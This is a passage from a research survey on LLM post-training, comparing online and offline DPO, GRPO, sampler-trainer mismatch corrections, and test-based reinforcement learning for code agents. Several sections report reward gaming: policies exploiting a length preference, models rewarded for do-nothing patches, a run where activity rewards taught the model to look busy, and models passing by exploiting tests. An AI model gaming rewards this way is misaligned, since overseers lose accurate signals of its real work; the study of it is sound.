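Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the comparison on requests that users had sent to ChatGPT, with a reward model in place of the verifier. The reference model stayed fixed in every run, which makes this a cleaner test of the effect of fresh answers. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges answers and win rates are corrected for length, the starting model scored 27.3%, offline DPO 53.2% and online DPO 83.1%. DPO that updated the answer-generating model every ten steps reached 81.6%. Since offline DPO trailed online DPO by 30 points with the same fixed reference, training on old answers probably reduces the gain by itself, at least on this task.

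Whether online DPO or GRPO did better depended on the test. Online DPO scored 83.1% on AlpacaEval and GRPO 75.2%, but on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4 with GPT-4o as the judge. The chat runs also needed more frequent updates to the model that generated the responses. Training went through all 1,000 prompts in 32 steps, and updating that model only every 100 steps was too unstable to use.

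The team then combined the two kinds of reward, using online DPO throughout. GPT-4o judged the chat tests.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

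Training on chat alone lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 12 points, and training on chat after mathematics erased all the gains from the mathematics stage. Mixing both in each batch kept nearly all of the mathematical gain and gave slightly better chat scores than chat-only training. The high chat scores of the two-stage runs are harder to interpret. The model trained on mathematics and then chat outscored the chat-only model, but this may be because it trained on more chat data (100,000 samples, whereas the chat-only model saw 1,000 prompts).

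### The studies of 2024

Training on new answers from the updated model can improve accuracy more than training on additional answers from the old one. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-70B-chat for four rounds on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers paired right solutions with wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. To test whether the later rounds helped only by supplying more pairs, the researchers also ran a single round with twice as many pairs, the same number as in two rounds. This gave 74.8%, about three points below the 78.0% reached after two rounds.

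Learning from wrong solutions also mattered. Imitating only the correct solutions, as in the first round of STaR, gave 65.2%. This imitation raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, because the two are similar in style and in most of their steps. Ordinary DPO also uses the wrong solutions, but it reached only 61.8% on the same pairs. Reaching 73.1% required adding a term to the DPO loss that directly rewards a high probability for the correct solution.

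Pang and colleagues call that term crucial, while Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from it. A plausible explanation is that plain DPO lowered the probability of the correct solutions in Pang and colleagues' experiment, which its loss permits, and the added term reversed this. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, that probability did not fall much even without the term. Pang and colleagues also tested plain DPO offline, with a single batch of solutions from the starting model and some human-written solutions among the winners, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues tried the term only in semi-online and online runs. Generating new answers during training may have the same effect as the term. But the models and problems also differ, and neither team varied these factors separately.

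*AIPO* (2024), a method for general instructions, gives similar evidence from outside mathematics. It kept the total number of preference pairs constant and varied how many rounds they were split into. More rounds improved the results but also made the answers longer, because the policy learned to exploit a preference for length. Answers grew longer for the same reason in the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues.

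Other studies that year compared DPO with PPO to explain why DPO often led on academic benchmarks while the best-known commercial assistants relied on PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found PPO ahead in every one of their tests, from dialogue to competitive programming, and attributed its weak results elsewhere largely to poor tuning. To perform well, PPO needed large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. A similar moving reference stabilised online DPO a year later.

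Xu and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to preference data that cover too few of the possible answers. Suppose the reference policy writes each of two answers half the time and never writes a third, and the data contain only one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time, the third 90% of the time and the second never minimises the DPO loss. PPO would not produce this policy, because the KL penalty on an answer that the reference never writes is infinite. In a small simulation with eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 11% to 23%. The researchers also improved DPO on real data by reducing the difference between the answers in the dataset and those the model would write.

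In comparisons such as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the loss, the reward model and the newness of the answers all differ, so any of the three could explain a lead for PPO. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave DPO new answers and the same source of reward as GRPO, most of the difference disappeared. This suggests that DPO's reputation as the weaker method came more from offline data than from its loss. However, they did not test PPO, and their 8-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the 34-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues used for programming contests.

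### Why large runs train on old answers

If an online run must finish one batch of attempts before starting the next, slow attempts leave GPUs idle. When most attempts take a minute and one takes an hour, most of them wait for 59 minutes. In programming tasks, some attempts end within minutes and others last for hours or days. According to Lambert, large runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time, so the waiting is expensive. Developers therefore let the model keep generating attempts while training continues. However, an attempt that began under version 100 of the weights may then reach the trainer at version 108, eight updates out of date.

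*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that some of this lag builds up while the model writes the attempt and some while the finished attempt waits in a queue. Discarding the oldest attempts tends to remove the hardest problems, from which the model has most to learn, because those problems tend to produce long attempts, which gather the most lag. The same effect can make old attempts look worse than they are. In the system described in *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of up-to-date attempts were correct, against 55.6% of those one update old. The older attempts were also 47% longer, and the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty. This result does not establish that training on old attempts is harmless, because it concerns only their quality, and a lag of one update is small.

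Larger lags do hurt training. *GAC* (2026) reports that GRPO lost accuracy at a lag of 16 updates and collapsed at 32. The paper's method, which controls gradient alignment, averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks at a lag of 16 with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. GRPO without lag averaged 53.8%.

Even a run without lag is not strictly online, because developers use different software to write answers (the sampler) and to train the model (the trainer). Zhang, Chai and colleagues explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (2026) that the sampler produces one token after another while the trainer evaluates whole batches at once. The two programs add the same numbers in a different order, and computer arithmetic rounds after every step. In a four-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The sampler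 and the trainer can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. Developers often widen this gap by running the sampler at lower precision for speed.

### Truncated importance sampling

The standard correction for answers sampled from another policy is *importance sampling*. It weights each answer by p(y)/q(y), where p is the policy in training and q is the sampler. PPO uses the same kind of ratio. The weighting makes the gradient correct on average. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 to about 0.00004. A few answers would then dominate the batch.

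Most systems weight each token separately, and *truncated importance sampling* also caps the weight, usually at 2. A token with a probability of 30% under the trainer and 20% under the sampler gets a weight of 1.5. If the probabilities are 2% and 0.1%, the cap reduces the weight from 20 to 2. This makes the updates steadier, but they are no longer correct on average. Li and Liu calculate that the bias of token-level weights can grow with the square of the answer's length, while weights for whole answers have no bias but a variance that can grow exponentially with length.

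*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) tested truncated importance sampling on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K for 100 updates. The sampler received new weights only after 96 updates, so the run was almost offline. Across three runs, uncorrected GRPO climbed to 73–74% and then fell to 10–28%, while GRPO with truncated importance sampling ended at 76–79%. When the sampler received new weights every 64 updates, uncorrected GRPO did not collapse and ended at 74–78%. *GAC* found a collapse at a lag of only 32, so no single limit is safe for every model, task and learning rate.

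These results depended on finding and correcting implementation errors. In the first set-up, the uncorrected runs were supposed to use PPO's clip, but the software compared the policy with its own recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's, so the ratio was always 1 and the clip had no effect. In a second set-up, truncated importance sampling had seemed to fail, with rewards near zero, because a queue fed the first 48 answers to the model 33 times. Once every update got a new batch, the method reached 67–68% on test problems. Both errors favoured the new method that Pan was testing, and on the first set-up its lead disappeared after the corrections. The effects of such errors can be larger than the differences between methods that these comparisons report.

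*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* describes a method with truncated importance sampling that beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by up to six percentage points on AIME, or fewer than two problems. The method also changes the KL term, so this result does not isolate the effect of truncation.

### Score centering

Importance sampling treats all of the mismatch between sampler and trainer alike. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) argue that one part of it causes most of the harm. If every answer earns a reward of 1, the policy gradient averages zero when the answers come from the trainer's own policy, but not when they come from a slightly different sampler.

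Suppose the trainer gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, while the sampler gives each 50%. The gradient of log-probability with respect to A's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is 0.4 when A is sampled and −0.6 when B is. The average gradient is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0 under the trainer's probabilities, but 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1 under the sampler's. Even with a constant positive reward, the average update therefore lowers A's probability towards the sampler's 50%.

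In general, write s for the gradient of the next token's log-probability under the trainer and s̄ for its average under the sampler. The expected update at a given point in an answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to a higher reward. The drift makes the trainer imitate the sampler. This would be harmless if the sampler were fixed, but it is a distorted copy of the trainer and gets the trainer's new weights after each update. The same distortion then shifts its probabilities again, so the error builds up. GRPO's group average reduces the drift but does not remove it, because advantages average to zero only over complete answers to a problem. After a mistake halfway through an answer, the expected advantage is negative.

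*Score centering* subtracts s̄ from s, so in the example the two gradients become 0.5 and −0.5, and their average under the sampler is zero. Computing s̄ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary, and storing these probabilities for 1,024 long answers would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer. This added less than 1% to the running time.

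The researchers tested score centering on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter model, by reducing the sampler's precision in stages. At eight bits, training was stable for 800 steps without any correction. When they also cut the sampler's stored context to four bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached a training accuracy of 52% and truncated importance sampling reached 51%. At the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. The advantage over truncated importance sampling therefore appeared only under a mismatch that developers would normally avoid. The researchers chose this mismatch because they reasoned that drift accumulates, so a short run with a severe mismatch can stand in for a long run with a mild one. That is reasonable, but they did not test it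 by doing a long run with a mild mismatch.

In a test on old answers, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and new sampler weights every 64 steps, score centering worked better with importance sampling than alone. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, explain that centering removes the drift, but the value it gives each token still depends on how the old sampler would have continued the answer, and the current policy might continue it differently. The problem is greater when the model acts in an environment, because a different action leads to different observations later. They add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the sampler, whose weights are updated at every refresh. Combined with truncated importance sampling, this gave the best results on all six of their agentic tasks. On AppWorld, which tests the use of apps, it scored 14.3% higher than score centering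 with or without importance sampling.

Developers disagree about whether they need such corrections. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem that a simple learning-rate schedule can fix. Marek and Ryabinin consider exact agreement between the sampler and the trainer impractical because it would slow generation too much. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, report that exact agreement reduced the sampler's speed by only 8.7% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Once the numerical differences were gone, only the lag remained, and uncapped importance sampling was enough to correct it. Their method, REINFORCE Zero, stayed stable for 20,000 updates and trained a model to use tools at a lag of 64. It completed training steps 2.4 times as fast as a synchronous run with the same matched software. The team includes developers of that software, but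 a run of this length tests slowly accumulating errors more directly than Pan's 100 updates or Marek and Ryabinin's 800.

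## Experiments with execution feedback on code

The result of running a program can serve as a reward, as in CodeRL, or as text that the model reads before it tries again. Many experiments use both, so control runs are needed to tell which one produced a gain.

### RLEF: three tries with feedback

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 models to read test results and repair their own programs. The model had up to three tries at each contest problem from CodeContests. After each try, the researchers ran the program on the problem's public tests, which contestants can see. If a test failed, they added the input, the expected output and the actual output (or the error trace) to the conversation and asked for another program. The conversation ended when the public tests passed or after the third try.

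The model earned a reward of +1 if its final program passed every public and hidden test and −1 if it failed any, with a penalty of 0.2 for each response without valid code. The hidden tests matter because the feedback shows the expected outputs of the public tests, which a model could copy into its next program. Training used PPO with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model.

The researchers counted every program the model wrote. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in two settings. In the first, the model wrote at most three programs and gave one final answer. In the second, it wrote 100 programs and submitted ten, at least one of which had to be correct.

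| Model | Programs allowed | Before RLEF | After RLEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 27.5 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 24.8 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 50.3 | 54.5 |

The paper's text twice gives the 70B model's result with three programs as 38.0% instead of 40.1%. Both figures are well above AlphaCodium's 29%. AlphaCodium is an elaborate prompting system built on GPT-4 that chose five submissions from 100 programs. The 70B run used 2,304 GPUs for about 20 hours.

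RLEF raised the 70B model's score by 46% in relative terms with three programs, but by only 8% with 100. Before RLEF, the model could already solve half the problems given enough tries, so the training mostly reduced the number of tries it needed. Gehring and colleagues take the smaller gain as further evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less diverse.

To test whether the trained models used the feedback, the researchers replaced it with the results of running a wrong program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors, and their pass@1 fell further below the score with real feedback as the number of allowed tries grew. Pass@10 fell only slightly, because the models still proposed different programs, some of which were correct. RLEF had therefore taught the models both to use the content of the messages and to stop resubmitting the same failed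 program, which the untrained models often did.

In another control, the 8B model trained with the same reward but received only a request to try again. It reached 10.9%, barely above its starting score. This control may overstate the value of the messages because it also removed the rule that ended a conversation once the public tests passed. Without that rule, the model had to write two more programs even when the first was good.

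Training on single tries more cleanly separates the use of execution as a reward from its use as feedback. A 70B model trained only on test rewards, one program at a time, scored 32.9% when later given three tries with feedback, 5.4 points above the starting model. Training on whole conversations added another 7.2 points.

After training, the 8B model was worse at solving problems without feedback. Its score with three independent programs instead of a conversation fell from 11.8% to 9.7%, while the 70B model's rose from 26.2% to 30.3%. The 8B model's gain therefore came from using test results to repair its programs, and it would lose that gain if deployed without them.

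### Preference pairs and partial credit from tests

Tests can also supply preference pairs for DPO by matching programs that pass every test with programs that fail. If every program for a problem fails, a developer can still rank them by the number of tests passed, preferring one that passes nine of ten tests to one that passes three. This gives pairs on hard problems, but the preferred program is still wrong, and DPO cannot distinguish real progress from a shortcut that can never pass the tenth test.

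On hard programming problems, the evidence so far favours reinforcement learning over training on preference pairs with DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO, and their PPO model solved 22.4% of the CodeContests test problems when it generated 1,000 programs per problem and ten were submitted. DPO may have done worse partly because it was trained on offline data.

Supervised fine-tuning on successful programs alone helped even less. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 conversations that ended in a correct program and fine-tuned the 70B model on them. Its score fell from 27.5% to 27.2%.

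Partial credit can also be built into the reward. An attempt earns the share of tests it passes, instead of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Failed attempts in the same group can then earn different rewards, so GRPO can learn from them. But *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that found no consistent improvement from this reward on contest problems, where it can reinforce brute-force solutions that pass the easy tests. The same reward did much worse on whole repositories.

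### From contest problems to repositories

A contest solution is a short, self-contained program. To fix a bug in a repository, a model must find the fault among many files, change the code without breaking anything else, and often run commands to see what happens. Training on such tasks also requires a working copy of each project with the right versions of its dependencies.

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided this problem by not running the code during training. They collected 11 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from GitHub and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the full text of the relevant files and wrote a patch. A badly formatted answer scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1 according to how closely its text matched the patch the project had merged. They used these scores to train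 Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO.

The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. It gives some credit to almost every attempt, but it measures wording instead of behaviour. If the correct line is "if n >= 0:" and the model writes "if n > 0:", the lines have a similarity of 0.95, although the program fails at zero. A correct fix that takes a different approach may score much lower.

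The trained model nevertheless solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks. Training accounts for only part of this result, because the model wrote 500 patches for each task and the researchers ran up to 30 model-written tests to choose which one to submit. The model also improved on five kinds of task outside its training, including mathematics, which is better evidence that it learned something general from the reward. Supervised fine-tuning based on the same pull requests lowered the average on those tasks.

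Most later work runs the tests. A repository task usually has two kinds:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass and should continue to do so.

The standard reward is 1 if the final patch passes both sets of tests in full and 0 otherwise. Golubev and colleagues (*Training long-context, multi-turn software engineering agents with reinforcement learning*, 2025) and the DeepSWE project (2025) used test outcomes to train agents that read files, edit code and run commands before submitting a patch.

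*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes execution-based training for software agents in a much longer recipe. Its 30-billion-parameter model scored 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while Nvidia's earlier Nemotron-3-Nano, built on the same pre-trained model, scored 38.8%. The two recipes differ in many other ways, including a distillation stage, so the 11-point gap does not measure the effect of test rewards. Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 69.2%, and the Nvidia team lists stronger agentic reinforcement learning as future work.

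A model's average score can rise while its performance on some tasks falls. In *One to More, More to One*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an Alibaba model on a mixture of repository tasks, and it improved on some categories but got worse on others. They then trained separate copies on data services and security, on user-facing applications, and on systems and tools, and combined the copies into one model. The combined model scored 86.2% on SWE-bench Pro V2, a harder benchmark, 4.6 points above its starting model. Performance on some tasks still fell during the first round of specialised training, so separating the categories was not enough to prevent losses.

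### Where the training tasks come from

Test-based training needs thousands of repositories that install and run reliably. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) automated this setup in *SWE-rebench V2* and released 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages from 3,617 repositories.

The researchers began with about 580,000 merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed or added tests. For each repository, a language-model agent worked out how to install the project and run its tests, revising its scripts when something failed. The researchers ran the full test suite before and after the human fix. They kept a task only if at least one test changed from failing to passing and three repeated runs gave the same results, because a test that fails at random would produce random rewards. Three language models also rated the issue description, and all three had to find it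 clear enough to implement.

About 5.5% of the candidates remained. The team also released more than 120,000 tasks based on pull requests without a linked issue. A model wrote the problem descriptions for these tasks. They are easier to produce, but the model saw the solution and could reveal part of it in the description, so the team filtered out suspicious cases.

Repeated runs can reveal unstable tests, but not tests that consistently require something missing from the task description. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore label tasks that may have overly strict tests or vague descriptions, and let developers decide whether to train on them.

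### Partial credit on repository tests

GRPO learns only from groups of responses whose rewards differ. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, only 47.9% of groups met this condition under an all-or-nothing reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised the number of useful groups, but training soon collapsed.

The cause was the make-up of the test suites. Most tests in a repository are pass-to-pass tests, and a patch that changes nothing passes all of them. Among patches that changed any result, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages, so the model was learning that the safest patch is one that does nothing.

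CodeLift, the method that the researchers propose, weights tests by how the current attempts behave on them. It puts tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches into one group, and does the same with patches that have identical results. The weight of a test group g is

$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h},$$

where d_g is the share of patch groups that fail it.

Suppose a task has ten tests. Seven check existing behaviour, two check one requested change and one checks another. Patch A makes only the first change, patch B makes neither, and patch C makes only the second. None breaks existing behaviour. The all-or-nothing reward is 0 for all three. The pass rates are 90%, 70% and 80%, so A beats C only because its change has two tests instead of one. CodeLift gives the seven old tests no weight because every patch passes them. Two of the three patches fail each of the other two groups of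 tests, so each group gets a weight of one half, and A, B and C score 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

CodeLift also gives credit within an attempt. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the system saves the state of the code and later scores it with the hidden tests. If the agent makes a good edit and then spoils it, the steps up to the good edit can still earn a positive advantage.

| Reward (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks |
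|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0 | 12.2 |
| All tests or nothing | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| Harmonic mean of the two pass rates | 34.5 | 16.9 |
| CodeLift without saved states | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| CodeLift | 38.3 | 20.2 |

Scores are pass@1 in percent. Simply balancing the two kinds of test prevented the collapse but gave no real advantage over all-or-nothing rewards, so partial credit helps only if the weights are right. Most of CodeLift's lead on SWE-bench Verified came from scoring the saved states, while almost all of its lead on the harder tasks of SWE-bench Pro came from the weights.

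Each result comes from a single training run. In a second setting, the starting model already solved 34.6% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. CodeLift raised this to just under 36%, and all-or-nothing training left it almost unchanged. The benefit may therefore shrink as the starting model improves.

### Retrying after a failed patch

In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the design of RLEF to repositories. During training, an agent made eight independent attempts at each task. After each failure, the system restored the original code and started a second attempt, in which the agent could read its failed patch and the test output. Each attempt kept its own reward, so a successful retry did not raise the reward of the failed patch. GRPO compared all attempts at the same task, including retries.

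The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 4,518 tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 27.9% to 38.9%, and FC-SWE raised it to 41.7%. With a second attempt after a failure, the scores were 36.3% for the original model, 48.5% with GRPO and 52.8% with FC-SWE.

Because FC-SWE also trained on more attempts than GRPO did, the team ran a version that gave the model only the original issue on retries. This version reached 40.4% on the first attempt, so roughly half of FC-SWE's small first-attempt gain over GRPO came from the additional attempts and half from the failure reports.

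The most informative comparison is between second attempts in which the model read the report of its failure and those in which it started again without it. The table gives the percentage of problems failed on the first attempt that each model solved on the second.

| Model | With the failure report | Starting again without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| After GRPO | 15.7 | 18.6 |
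| After FC-SWE | 19.0 | 17.0 |

The first two models did worse when given the report. A failed patch may lead a model to repeat the same mistake, and the report helped only after training on such retries. Even the FC-SWE model's rate fell to 15.7% when it was shown the failed patch without the test output.

The table also shows that FC-SWE's lead over GRPO shrinks from 4.3 points to about 2.5 if the GRPO model starts again from scratch on its second attempt. That approach suits the GRPO model better, raising its two-attempt solve rate from 48.5% to about 50%. The retries also had access to the output of the benchmark's hidden tests, which a programmer with a new bug would not have. The team chose the FC-SWE checkpoint partly by its results on 100 of the 500 test tasks, which may slightly inflate its score.

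Self-distillation uses an error message in another way, as a signal for each token of the failed attempt. The model scores the attempt twice, once as it originally saw the problem and once with the error message added to the prompt. For token y_t of the attempt, the signal is

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where f is the error message and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before y_t. If the message lowers the probability of a wrong loop bound from 60% to 6%, that token gets a signal of −2.3, while the unaffected lines around it get almost none. A test reward would have penalised every token of the program equally.

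The method needs no stronger teacher, but it assumes that the model can interpret what the message implies. This assumption may not hold, since Liufu and colleagues found that their models gained nothing from failure reports until they had trained on those reports. However, their experiment did not test whether models can recognise a mistake in finished code, which may be easier than repairing it.

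### A run that became stable but did not learn

Most published experiments on repositories succeeded, but Verma (2026) describes a failure in detail in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma used GRPO to train all the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests.

In the first run, the entropy of the policy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps, and its answers shrank to about four tokens. Verma changed the setup over five more runs. A KL penalty and a limit on the updates that reduce entropy most kept the second run from collapsing. In the fourth run, partial rewards for activity, such as running commands or changing the code, gave the first steady reward signal. The fifth run, with a constant learning rate, collapsed again after about 20 steps. The sixth, with a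 falling learning rate and stronger limits, remained stable for 146 steps.

The model didn't learn to fix bugs. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no success. The partial rewards still provided a training signal in such groups, but they rewarded the model for looking busy, and it learned to do that.

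Verma concludes that a model of this size cannot solve enough repository bugs for outcome rewards to work in this set-up. The other experiments suggest that size was not the main obstacle. Liufu and colleagues' model had only four billion parameters, but it came from a newer generation, solved 27.9% of test tasks before training, and had 16 times as many tasks to learn from. A run needs a starting model that succeeds often enough on the training tasks, and a small recent model may do so where a larger, older one does not. Verma recommends on-policy distillation as the solution, but tried it only on school-level word problems, where the gain of about one point was not statistically significant.

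### Scoring code without a trusted test suite

Many programming tasks have no tests, but a learned reward model such as SWE-RM can score a patch without running it. Rewarding the model being trained for its own confidence takes even fewer resources. This approach assumes that the model is more often right when its confidence is high.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four confidence-based rewards with test-based GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One of them, which rewards low entropy in the next-token distribution, reached 16.6% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, higher than the 15.4% GRPO reached after 100. But all four then levelled off or declined, and the worst fell to 9.3%. Under the confidence-based rewards, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, because the model is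 easily confident about short, routine text. GRPO's answers stayed at about 5,300 tokens. Starting with a confidence reward and then switching to tests did not perform significantly better than using tests throughout.

This agrees with the theory of sharpening, which helps only where the model's favoured answer is right.

A model can also write its own tests, but they tend to repeat its misunderstandings of the task. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a fixed set of patches, only 26.8% of those that passed the model's tests were correct. Preference pairs built from such tests would often mark an incorrect patch as the preferred one.

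The researchers trained the model to write more demanding tests. For each training task, the model produced a patch and a test. The researchers made faulty variants of the patch, used the benchmark's hidden tests to confirm that these were wrong, and rewarded the model for each variant that its test rejected. The reward for a correct patch was larger than all the other rewards combined, so the model could not do well by writing good tests alone.

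After supervised fine-tuning and this reinforcement learning, 41.7% of the accepted patches in the fixed set were correct. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. When the model used its own tests to choose among eight patches, it solved 50.5%, up from 33.5%. These gains are large, but most of the accepted patches were still wrong. The training and test tasks also came from the same benchmark, and two-thirds of the test tasks came from repositories the model had trained on.

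### What a passed test establishes

A program that passes its tests has given the expected results for certain inputs in a certain environment. In a repository, passing the pass-to-pass tests also shows that some existing behaviour still works. Passing does not show how the program behaves on other inputs, and a model can also pass by exploiting the tests. Passing also does not show that the code is good, and one of the successful programs that Gehring and colleagues print contains an unused variable.

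Tests can also reject correct code. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that a correct fix may fail because the tests call a function by a different name. Such a test penalises good work in training and lowers the benchmark score of a model that solved the problem.

Errors of this kind were part of the reason OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had also seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Several experiments described here rely on this benchmark. Their comparisons between two versions of one model remain useful because both versions faced the same faulty tests and had the same earlier exposure to the problems. The absolute scores are less trustworthy, and even a gain could partly reflect better recall of fixes the model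 had seen. Newer benchmarks have faults too. Zhao and colleagues excluded 113 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro from their category analysis after public reports of broken environments and unreliable grading.

New tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. *SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) generates them from a project's tests instead of its past changes. It records which functions a test file runs, deletes their contents, and asks the model to restore the behaviour from a written description. Combining up to nine test files makes the tasks larger. Among the 12 models tested, all older than the strongest models of late 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 restored everything most often, in 37.8% of tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 33.7%, but its average partial recovery was higher, at 59.7% against 51.3%. Giving credit for partial recovery can therefore change which model ranks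 first.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. A maintainer may refuse working code because it duplicates an existing function or is hard to read. A reward based only on tests does not reflect such objections. The similarity reward of Wei and colleagues reflects them a little, since it compares each patch with one that maintainers had accepted, but it also penalises good solutions that look different.

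## Training reports from Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 to the models of 2026

A training report describes how a developer built a model and how the model scored after each stage. These reports cover much larger models than most controlled experiments, but nearly all describe a single sequence of training stages. Readers can see how scores changed during a stage, but seldom what the finished model would have scored without it. The developer also chooses the benchmarks and decides how much of the data to release.

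### Tülu 3's last stage

Tülu 3 is a good first case because the Allen Institute for AI released its data, code and intermediate models. Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes with supervised fine-tuning and DPO before applying verifiable rewards. This last stage used PPO on 29,946 prompts: 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer earned 0, and an answer that exceeded the length limit lost 10.

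| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after | 405B before | 405B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety (six tests) | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

The gains were small and mostly confined to the skills in the training prompts. The 70B model's GSM8K score did not change, probably because the model already solved nearly all of the problems. The largest model gained most on MATH, but almost half of that gain only recovered what it had lost during DPO, before which it scored 63.4. The team also chose the final 8B checkpoint by its scores on MATH and on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, which slightly inflates those two results. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse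 on other tests.

The safety tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The 8B model's safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during DPO, then by another 1.7 points during training with verifiable rewards. The 405B model's average rose during that last stage, so the stage had no consistent effect on safety. Still, a developer who watched only the mathematics scores would have missed the drop in the smaller models.

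Lambert and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on an earlier checkpoint:

- Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward gave lower GSM8K scores than the verifier's reward alone, and noisier averages.
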